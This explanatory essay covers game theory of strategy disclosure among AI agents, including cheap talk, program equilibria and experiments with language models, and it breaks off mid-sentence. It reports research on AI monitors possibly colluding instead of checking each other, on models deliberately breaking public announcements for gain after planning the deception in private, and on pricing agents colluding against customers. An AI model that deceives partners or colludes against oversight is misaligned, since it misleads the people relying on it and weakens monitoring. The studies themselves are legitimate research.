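# How Disclosing Strategies Changes Cooperation Among AI Agents

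## What game are the agents playing, and what can be disclosed in it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people, firms or machines choose. In its usual models, each player settles on a strategy without seeing anyone else's. Disclosure lets one agent learn something, before anyone acts, about how another will act or about the private facts behind its choice. What it learns can range from a promise that nobody can check to the complete source code of the program that will make the other side's decision. Philosophers and economists took up the idea decades ago. It has become more practical now that companies deploy software agents that deal with each other, because source code exactly describes a program's behaviour and people have nothing like it.

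Most of this research asks whether disclosure helps agents cooperate. Here, cooperation means that the players reach an outcome that is better for all of them than the one they would otherwise get, though it may be worse for everyone else. Two pricing programs that keep prices high are cooperating in this sense, even though their customers pay more. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study cooperation mainly because they worry that AI systems assigned to check each other might collude instead.

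### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story behind its name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both keep quiet.

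Without the story, there are two players, and each chooses, not knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. A version with easy arithmetic has these payoffs, Player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the same game with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't change the players' incentives.

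A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, so the players needn't be selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning their own town's streets at 3. Each fund therefore cleans streets, though each would prefer that both give to global warming.

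A strategy is a player's full plan for the game, which in a single round is just an action. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so learning what Player 2 will do would not give Player 1 a reason to cooperate.

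Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, so let Player 1 cooperate with probability *p* and Player 2 with probability *q*. Player 1's expected payoff is then

3*q* − *p*

because it receives 3 whenever Player 2 cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself. Player 1 controls only *p*, and raising *p* always lowers its payoff, so no amount of randomising beats plain defection.

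A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Both players would gain 2. Flood and Dresher seem to have thought this counted against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games.

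A player's punishment payoff, which matters later, is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the Dilemma, the worst Player 2 can do to Player 1 is defect, and Player 1's best reply is to defect as well, so Player 1's punishment payoff is 0. Player 2 can't force Player 1 down to −1, because Player 1 gets −1 only by cooperating with a defector. The punishment payoff equals the equilibrium payoff here, but the two can differ in other games.

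### When the obstacle is doubt

Agents can fail to cooperate even when neither would gain by betraying the other. In the Stag Hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other does. But a hunter who isn't sure what the partner will do may take the hare to be safe, and the partner may reason the same way.

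The Stag Hunt therefore has two equilibria in which neither hunter randomises. In one both hunt stag, in the other both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. Equilibrium selection is the question of which one the players reach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and a failed stag hunt 0. A hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *q* expects 4*q* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, and so should hunt stag only when *q* is above 75%. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and treats the odds as even, hunts hare. Information about the other player's plan is therefore very valuable in a game like this.

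### What repetition does without disclosure

The best-known way to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat the game. In the infinitely repeated version, each player values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where the discount factor *d* lies between 0 and 1. The mathematics is the same if *d* is instead the probability that there will be a next round.

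Strategies can now respond to history. Take permanent retaliation, which game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect forever. Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating gets

2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*)

while a player who defects today gets 3 now and then, at best, 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which works out to *d* ≥ 1/3. The threat is believable too. Once retaliation starts, both players are defecting, and neither can gain by being the only one to stop.

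A threshold of 1/3 is low. If *d* is the chance of another round, the game lasts one and a half rounds on average at the threshold, and the prospect of retaliation still holds cooperation together. But this depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid 1 instead of 2, the threshold would be 2/3. It also depends on there being no known last round. Two players who both know that they will meet exactly a hundred times have no reason to cooperate in round 100, hence none in round 99, and the argument runs back to the start. (Real people mostly ignore this argument until the last few rounds.)

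The larger difficulty is that repetition allows too many outcomes. The folk theorem is a family of results showing, roughly, that patient players can sustain nearly any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least the punishment payoff. In this Dilemma, that includes mutual cooperation, endless mutual defection, and taking turns at defecting for an average of 1 each. Another is a lopsided deal in which Player 1 cooperates every round and Player 2 in only two rounds out of five, for averages of 0.2 and 2.6. Conitzer and Oesterheld give this range of outcomes as one reason not to base the case for cooperation on repetition. Another reason is that some games, such as nuclear war, are played only once. They also call the solution brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, where news of a defection spreads through a social network, small changes in the parameters switched the largest group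 able to sustain cooperation from everyone to no one.

### Five things an agent might learn

Disclosure is attractive because it might bring about cooperation in a single round, while retaliation needs many. How much it helps depends on what the agent learns about the other agent's strategy.

The least an agent can get from another is an unchecked statement of intent, such as "I will cooperate." Game theorists call this cheap talk because saying it doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff or bind the speaker to cooperate.

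The most that one agent can learn about another's strategy is the other's full program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) uses the term open-source agent for a program whose source code other programs can read before they act, and treats such agents as models of institutions. Duclaux and colleagues likewise count company bylaws, constitutions and the weights of a neural network as programs in this sense. A full program specifies the agent's response to every possible opponent, which is far more than its next action. This makes possible a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among players who submit programs that read each other.

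A partial signal lies between these. For example, someone may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only that two agents come from the same company or model family. Duclaux and colleagues represent such a signal as a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. If the distribution puts all its probability on the true program, the agent has full transparency. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submitted, the agent has learned nothing and is back in the base game, the underlying game before any disclosure.

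A record of past play shows what an agent did, but others have to guess the rule behind its actions. The grim trigger relies on such a record, as do ratings on shopping sites. With a cooperative partner, an agent that always cooperates and one that retaliates forever after a single defection will both have records showing only cooperation, so nobody can tell them apart until somebody defects.

Finally, an agent may learn the other's private information, which game theorists call its type: its strength, costs or preferences. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes two researchers choosing a topic. One strictly prefers a particular topic and would like company. The other is happy with either topic as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher doesn't know the colleague's preference, the two may end up working apart. If the flexible researcher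 does know it, they can predict the colleague's choice and choose the same topic. Disclosure rarely solves the problem so easily when interests conflict, because a player may then gain by misreporting its type.

### Knowing a strategy and being bound by it

If Player 1 learns for certain that Player 2 will cooperate in the one-round Dilemma, it defects and gets 3. If it learns that Player 2 will defect, it still defects. Dafoe and colleagues make the general point that the players already know everything relevant about the game, so better understanding or communication can't help them.

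David Hume described a case of this kind in the eighteenth century. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help. If the neighbour helped today, the first farmer would see it but would still have no reason to return the favour tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving in turn does solve the Stag Hunt. If the first hunter goes after the stag, the second will see this and follow. The first hunter knows this, so he goes.

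A conditional commitment, a binding rule that makes one player's action depend on the rule the other has chosen, does produce cooperation in the Dilemma. If Player 1 binds itself to cooperate when Player 2's rule is to cooperate, and to defect otherwise, Player 2 gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. The condition is essential because if Player 1 had bound itself to cooperate unconditionally, Player 2 would have defected to get 3 instead of 2, leaving Player 1 with −1.

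The commitment works only if Player 2 knows the rule and Player 1 can't drop it at the last moment. Without knowing the rule, Player 2 has no reason to respond to it, and by the last moment Player 1 would gain 1 by dropping it. The philosopher David Gauthier wrote about "transparent" people whose intentions others can see, but a player might still abandon a visible intention once there is something to gain by ignoring it. Peter Danielson's work avoids this objection by treating the players as computer programs. The conditional strategy is then the algorithm that makes the decision, and there is no separate moment at which the player reconsiders.

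### Why software is different

Disclosure is more interesting for software agents than for people. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that game theorists have mostly had in mind human players or organisations run by humans. An AI agent differs because its source code determines its behaviour, so another party can sometimes predict that behaviour by reasoning about the code or by running a copy in a simulated environment, as *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) explains. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) adds that one can run many copies of an AI or erase its memory, and that a good enough simulation may leave the agent unsure whether it is being simulated.

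Different people may send copies of the same agent to act for them, so an agent can end up playing against a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that this almost never happens to humans. Developers can also change an agent's code to remove some of its options. Two developers who want to back out of a dangerous confrontation could take turns adding lines that rule out particular strategies, each checking the other's last change before making the next. People can use contracts and reputations for this purpose, but they can't edit themselves as developers can edit an agent.

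Even so, a software agent is not fully transparent. If its behaviour depends on randomness that nobody else can predict, a simulation shows only what it might do. Its preferences may change during the game, or its owners may reprogram them, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns. An owner can also publish one program and run another. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists credibility as a central challenge for commitments based on source code, and notes that the cryptographic tools used to support such commitments carry their own security risks.

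## Does talking about strategies help when nothing can be checked?

An agent that can't show its code or bind itself to a rule can still announce what it plans to do, propose a plan for both sides, or threaten to retaliate. In theory, such talk doesn't change the outcome of a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can help a good deal when the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other agent will do. Experiments with people mostly support this. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to interpret because a model may cooperate or defect for reasons largely unrelated to the messages.

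### A promise in the Dilemma

Suppose Player 1 says "I will cooperate" before the one-round Dilemma. Defecting earns each player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So Player 1 would gain by breaking the promise, and Player 2 would defect even if it believed the promise. Saying "I will cooperate if you do" doesn't help either, because nothing holds the speaker to it.

People sometimes cooperate after talking, and one explanation is that they dislike breaking their word. Suppose that breaking a promise lowers a player's payoff by more than 1. A player who has promised will then cooperate. But if Player 1 has promised, Player 2 gets 3 by staying silent and defecting, and only 2 by promising too. If Player 1 has stayed silent, Player 2 gets 0 by staying silent and −1 by promising. So the choice of whether to promise is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Honest players can escape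 it if they can promise to cooperate on condition that the other promises too, but then they are relying on honesty in place of a binding rule.

### When a listener has reason to believe

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a statement about one's plans is credible. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if the speaker really had that plan.

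In their example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one. Her message is self-committing because if Roberto believes it he will go there, which makes her want to go there too. It is also self-signalling because if she were going somewhere else, misleading him would leave her eating alone. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe her. A promise to cooperate in the one-round Dilemma is neither self-committing nor self-signalling, because Susan would want to break it if Roberto believed it, and would want him to believe it whatever she planned to do.

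Talk that passes both tests can still fail, because every game of this kind also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker might as well send random ones. Neither gains by changing alone. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language, since such people start from what words usually mean and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to lie. Lo (2007) addresses the same problem in *Language and Coordination Games* by building the players' common knowledge of a language into the model.

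Credible messages can also conflict. Suppose a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a different destination, each message is believable on its own, but the couple still hasn't agreed where to go. More talk helps up to a point. Rabin showed that with enough rounds, each player can expect at least its payoff in the other player's favourite equilibrium, because it can always give in.

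### Aumann's Stag Hunt

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a Stag Hunt in which a promise is self-committing but not self-signalling:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Player 1 thinks that Player 2 will hunt stag with probability *q*, hunting stag is worth 9*q* and hunting hare is worth 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), or 7 + *q*. Stag is the better choice only when *q* is above 7/8, so a player who is only fairly confident that the partner will hunt stag should hunt hare.

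Suppose Player 1 says "I will hunt stag." If Player 2 believes this and hunts stag, Player 1 gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But even if Player 1 has already decided to hunt hare, it still wants Player 2 to believe the promise, because it gets 8 if Player 2 hunts stag and only 7 if Player 2 hunts hare. Player 1 would therefore make the promise whether or not it meant to keep it, and Aumann concluded that the listener learns nothing from the statement. In the earlier Stag Hunt, a hare was worth 3 whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter had no such motive to mislead.

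Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate on stag a good deal. A speaker who expects to be believed and hasn't yet decided what to hunt does best by telling the truth, because persuading the partner to hunt stag and then not joining in yields 8 instead of 9. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses an action before sending a message, but much less clear if the message comes first.

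Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, most of them undergraduates. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly drawn partner, and one person in each pair could mark a written statement of what they intended to play. Charness used three Stag Hunts, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Across the three games, both players hunted stag in 86% of pairings with a message and 16% without one.

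When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, the figure was 38%. They still promised to hunt stag 82% of the time, but just over 40% of those promises were false. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost always, and two quickly settled on hare. So people were responding to something close to Farrell's distinction, even though under standard theory the order doesn't matter if the listener can't see the action.

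Charness also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma as a control, in which 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative. Writing a promise down evidently didn't make these people feel bound by it. Promises worked in the Stag Hunt because keeping them was in the senders' own interest.

Aumann's worry also has some support. In an earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness describes, both players sent messages. After both had announced stag, players hunted it only 50% of the time in a game with Aumann's incentives, compared with 96% in a game where hare hunters had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. When Charness used the same Aumann-style payoffs but let only one player send a message, both hunted stag 84% of the time. Talk can therefore help players coordinate even when they lack an incentive to be honest, but how reliably it helps seems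 to depend on details such as who speaks.

### Language models in coordination games

Language models can coordinate with very little talk. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played a four-player Stag Hunt. Their cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each agent could send the group a single word before acting. In groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%.

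The payoffs in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a study of adversarial players in the same kind of game, show why silence is so damaging. All four players get 10 if everyone hunts stag. Otherwise, stag hunters get 0 and hare hunters get 3. If an agent thinks each of the other three is 50% likely to hunt stag, the chance that all three do is one in eight, so it would average 1.25 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. It would need to be about 67% sure of each partner for stag to be the better choice. Hearing every other player say they will hunt stag can make it that confident. No player gains by tricking the others into hunting stag, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do.

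Payoffs like these make it about as easy as possible for talk to help agents coordinate. The prompt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* also makes it easier by telling agents to send a message that will help them coordinate. Success under such a prompt shows that models can settle on a signal and act on it, but it is weaker evidence that they would think to use a channel this way without being told.

Madmoun and Lahlou got a worse result from a ten-round public goods game. Four agents contributed tokens to a common pot, the experimenters multiplied the pot, and the agents could then spend tokens to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Punishment probably caused most of the loss,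 because each token spent on it destroyed three of another agent's tokens. Exploitation only moves tokens between agents, and higher contributions increase the total.

With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 457.9 to 480. But if the pot is split equally among the four players, as is usual, the higher multiplier also removes the conflict of interest. A contributor gets back the whole of each token, compared with 0.4 of it at the lower multiplier, and so loses nothing by contributing.

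### When the agents have characters to play

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of message across 26,880 games. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3), and a prompt made each agent cooperative or selfish. The pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (each agent would rather the other did the work, but the worst outcome is that neither does) and Harmony (cooperating is always better). Some games lasted one round and others lasted ten.

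Some agents wrote to each other in English, some sent ten numbers, and some stayed silent. As controls, other agents either produced random numbers without being told to communicate or received numbers from a random number generator.

The effect of talking on cooperation depended on the model. In the one-round Dilemma, English messages raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents from 0% to 14%. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 33% of the time after talking in English and 74% across the other conditions. Selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 2% of the time after talking in English and 53% after exchanging numbers. Payoff maximisers would have defected in all these conditions, so the differences can't come from the incentives of the game.

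Some of these differences may come from the prompts. The request for an English message also told agents to stay in character and be convincing, while the silent condition had no such instruction. Selfish agents may have defected more after talking because the prompt had just reminded them to be selfish. This can't explain the gap between English and numerical messages for Claude Haiku, because the request for numbers also told agents to stay in character.

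Less cooperation doesn't always mean that talk has failed. In one-round Stag Hunts between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperation rate was 52% in silence and 35% after English messages. The rate in silence is about what we would expect if the cooperative agent hunted stag and the selfish one hunted hare, which leaves the cooperative agent with nothing. If the selfish agent makes its plan clear, the cooperative agent does better to hunt hare too, which lowers the cooperation rate. Selfish agents could be open about their plans. In a Dilemma exchange that Buscemi and colleagues reproduce, the selfish agent argued for mutual defection and then defected.

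The numerical messages carried information. In the most common Snowdrift exchange between GPT-4o agents, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s, its payoff from mutual cooperation, and the selfish agent replied with ten 5s, its payoff from defecting alone. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether agents responded to such messages by checking whether an agent's action in the one-round games varied with the most common number it had received. It did in 21 of 60 tests when the agents had been asked to communicate, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from a random number generator.

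Noise could still change how much the agents cooperated overall. In the one-round Dilemma, cooperative pairs running on Mistral Large cooperated 59% of the time when they received numbers from the generator and 95% of the time otherwise. A change in cooperation after agents receive messages is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that they have understood each other.

### People playing with a model

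Talk had a large effect in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which paired 234 participants at two British universities with GPT-5.2 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Each participant played seven games, with a fresh copy of the model each time, and knew that the partner was an AI.

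People who couldn't chat cooperated in 49% of rounds. Those who could chat once, before the first round of each game, cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round raised this to 85%, an increase of less than one point. Both sides cooperated in 45% of rounds without chat, 81% with one chat per game, and 83% with a chat before every round.

None of this contradicts the theory, because the game repeats. If both players permanently retaliate against defection, cooperating earns each an expected 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points. Defecting at once earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, for an expected total of 105. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, worth 85 points to each player. Talking can help the players choose between the two, as in the Stag Hunt.

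Permanent retaliation isn't a very risky choice, either. A player deciding between it and constant defection should pick retaliation if the chance that their partner has also picked it is above about 27%, compared with the 87.5% chance of cooperation that Aumann's hunters needed. Even so, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of people defected every round without chat, and almost nobody did with chat.

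Chat doesn't seem to have made the model more cooperative. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98–100% of the games without chat, at least as often as in the games with chat. When cooperation broke down without chat, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases. So the model was already disposed to cooperate, presumably because of its training, and chat let people find that out. A model that talked just as warmly and then defected might have won the same trust in the first round.

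Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect less certain. The people who played the model without chat were in Birmingham, while those who chatted with it were in Lancaster, though Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter. People without chat also learned to cooperate as they played. Joint cooperation was 45 points higher with a single chat than with no chat in the first three games, and 30 points higher in the last three.

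A fourth group of participants chatted with another person before every round. Both sides cooperated in 69% of their rounds, compared with 83% when people chatted equally often with the model. The most common strategy was tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) with a person and unconditional cooperation with the model. These strategy estimates are rough because they depend on how people respond to defection, and fewer than one in six rounds with the chatting model followed a defection.

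Anwar and Georgalos also checked what speakers did after stating a rule, counting people and the model together. Speakers who had said they would cooperate if the other did so kept their word in 94–98% of the cases where the condition was met, but they carried out threats to punish in only 50%. The first figure isn't strong evidence of honesty, since keeping the promise earned 150 points and breaking it earned 105. The 50% figure comes from games with chat before every round, where players could use the chat to restore cooperation after a defection. The chance to talk again gives both sides a reason to forgive, which makes a threat of lasting retaliation less believable.

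### Do models keep their promises?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the honesty of nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, by giving them something to gain from breaking their word. The models played six one-round games for three to five players. Each model saw what every player had announced, including an announcement attributed to itself, and then chose privately. On average, the models departed from the announcements attributed to them in 56.6% of scenarios.

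That number is easy to misread because the experimenters, not the models, chose the announcements. They tested every distinct combination, including many that no sensible player would choose. In one of the games, Weakest Link, effort reduces a player's own payoff, and the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. If a model is assigned an announcement of 5 and everyone else has announced 0, dropping to 0 helps the model and doesn't hurt the group, but it still counts as a lie.

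Shi and colleagues separate lies of this kind from selfish ones and find that most deviations served the model's own payoff. They argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that these models often go against an earlier public statement when doing so gives them a better payoff.

In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models wrote their own announcements. They played six games over ten rounds, and in each round a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Where deception was most common, models had already planned it in private for more than 90% of the announcements they broke. In the experiment with assigned announcements, by contrast, most models usually broke the promise without mentioning in their reasoning that they were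 doing so. One likely reason is that these models hadn't written the announcements, so they had no lie to plan.

The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. It is therefore hard to say that any model generally keeps its word, and a partner can infer little from a good record in one game about how the model will act in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. When the two kinds met, payoff gaps opened in the first round and lasted through all ten. The models that treated announcements as binding did not learn to protect themselves through repetition alone.

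Some failures may come from confusion rather than deceit. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between language-model agents, reproduces several exchanges from repeated games. In one, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation, apparently having mixed up the two options. Other exchanges went well. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both sides then cooperated. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common each kind of exchange is. But an agent that receives the message "let's cooperate" can't tell from the words alone whether its partner means the same action by "cooperate".

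*Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an agent could keep but later breaks from those that its deployment never allowed it to keep. For instance, a chatbot might offer to check back tomorrow when nothing will start it running again. Better incentives wouldn't help, and a more honest model would help only if it also knew what it was able to do. The same applies to a threat to retaliate in a later round if the agent won't be running then.

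## Why does reading each other's code make cooperation an equilibrium?

A promise to cooperate fails in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma because the speaker can break it. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then plays the game. A player can still submit a program that defects, but the other program can now respond by defecting too, which is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

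### The program game

Start from a base game for two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂. In the corresponding program game, Player 1 submits a program X and Player 2 submits a program Y, neither knowing what the other will submit. X takes the text of Y as its input and outputs an action in the base game, X(Y). Y does the same with the text of X. The players then receive the base game's payoffs for those two actions, so Player 1 gets

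U₁(X, Y) = u₁(X(Y), Y(X))

and Player 2 gets u₂ for the same pair of actions. X and Y form a program equilibrium if U₁(X, Y) ≥ U₁(X′, Y) for every program X′ that Player 1 could submit, and the same holds for Player 2.

X appears twice on the right-hand side of the formula because it determines Player 1's action and is also the input Y uses to determine Player 2's action. In the base game, a player controls only its own action.

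The definition requires every program to finish running, because two programs that each waited for the other's answer would never act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a programming language without loops, so every program stops. A player who submits a faulty program receives a lower payoff than in any outcome of the base game.

### A program that cooperates with its copies

The simplest cooperative program has one rule: if the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. Duclaux and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Here is the program game for the Dilemma if players can submit only CliqueBot or a program that ignores its input:

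| | CliqueBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If Player 1 switches to any other program, the two texts differ, so Player 2's CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

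Defecting still dominates cooperating in the base game, but dominance compares a player's actions while holding the other player's action fixed. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so a player who defects while the other still cooperates gains 1. A player who abandons CliqueBot gains that 1 but loses the 3 from the other player's cooperation, because the other program responds by defecting, and so ends up 2 worse off.

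"Always defect" is therefore not a dominant program, even though defecting is a dominant action. No program is dominant when players can submit any program, because for each one there is a possible opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all the others.

Permanent retaliation in the repeated game deters defection in a similar way, but it takes effect only in the next round. CliqueBot responds within the same round, so cooperation doesn't depend on the discount factor.

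CliqueBot just compares the other program's file with its own, which always finishes and doesn't require understanding the other program or predicting what it will do. Tennenholtz traces this approach to John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

The program needs its own text for the comparison, but a programmer can't paste a complete copy into it, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. One solution is for the computer to supply each program with its own source code. Another is to write the program as a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text without reading it from anywhere. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, notes that the results are the same either way.

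### Who thought of it

At least four people described this program before it had a settled name. Oesterheld credits the economist Preston McAfee, in 1984, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, with showing that it leads to cooperation. Howard was interested in an older argument that completely rational players who know everything about the situation should cooperate even in a single round. A program that recognises itself makes that argument concrete, because each player's reasoning is a text that the other can inspect.

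Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz later presented the same program, and both proved folk theorems for games of this kind. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium", but accounts differ on who deserves credit for the concept. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with it and Tennenholtz with formalising it, perhaps because McAfee's paper was only a technical report.

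### Why the programs don't go round in circles

A more obvious rule than CliqueBot's is "I'll do whatever you do." If both players adopt it in the Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine what happens. If one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each shop's price would then have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible.

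One solution is to decide in advance what happens when the rules fail to settle on an outcome. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), players submit rules that depend on each other's actions, and everyone gets the worst payoff in the game if the rules don't lead to an outcome that all of them accept. This produces cooperation in the Dilemma, but the result depends heavily on the penalty. With four or more players, any combination of actions can be an equilibrium, because the players can choose rules that trigger the penalty for everyone if any one player switches to a different rule.

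In 1971, Nigel Howard (a different Howard) had built an infinite hierarchy in which players choose actions at the lowest level, and the rules at each higher level respond to the other player's rules one level down. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model found few applications because of its complexity.

Their own solution is simpler. Each player chooses a commitment device, meaning anything that acts for the player according to a fixed rule, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer. A device may respond to the other player's *device* but not to the action that device produces, so any pair of devices leads to exactly one pair of actions. Each shop's advertisement would have to state a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both charge $450 and neither has to recalculate.

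CliqueBot meets this requirement because it looks only at text. The lawyers in another of their examples, a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, also meet it. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

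Conditional commitments don't always benefit outsiders. Kalai and colleagues give the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. Earlier work had shown that these promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, even though they sound good for customers. A shop gains nothing by cutting its price because its rivals can match the cut at once.

### How many outcomes can programs enforce?

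Tennenholtz extended CliqueBot to any game with any number of players. Everyone submits the same text, which contains an agreed strategy for each player and a list of punishments. Each program receives its player's identity as input, so the same text can assign different actions to different players. If a single player submits a different text, the other programs use the listed strategies that hold that player to its punishment payoff. Nobody gains by deviating as long as the agreed strategies give each player at least its own punishment payoff.

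These programs can randomise, but each does so independently, which rules out some attractive bargains. Kalai and colleagues use this game, in which fighting is always the better action:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best fair outcome is for exactly one player to give way, with even odds as to which, for an average of 5 each. In a repeated game they could take turns. In a single round they need something like a coin that both of them can see. If each player instead fights with probability *f*, independently of the other, each expects

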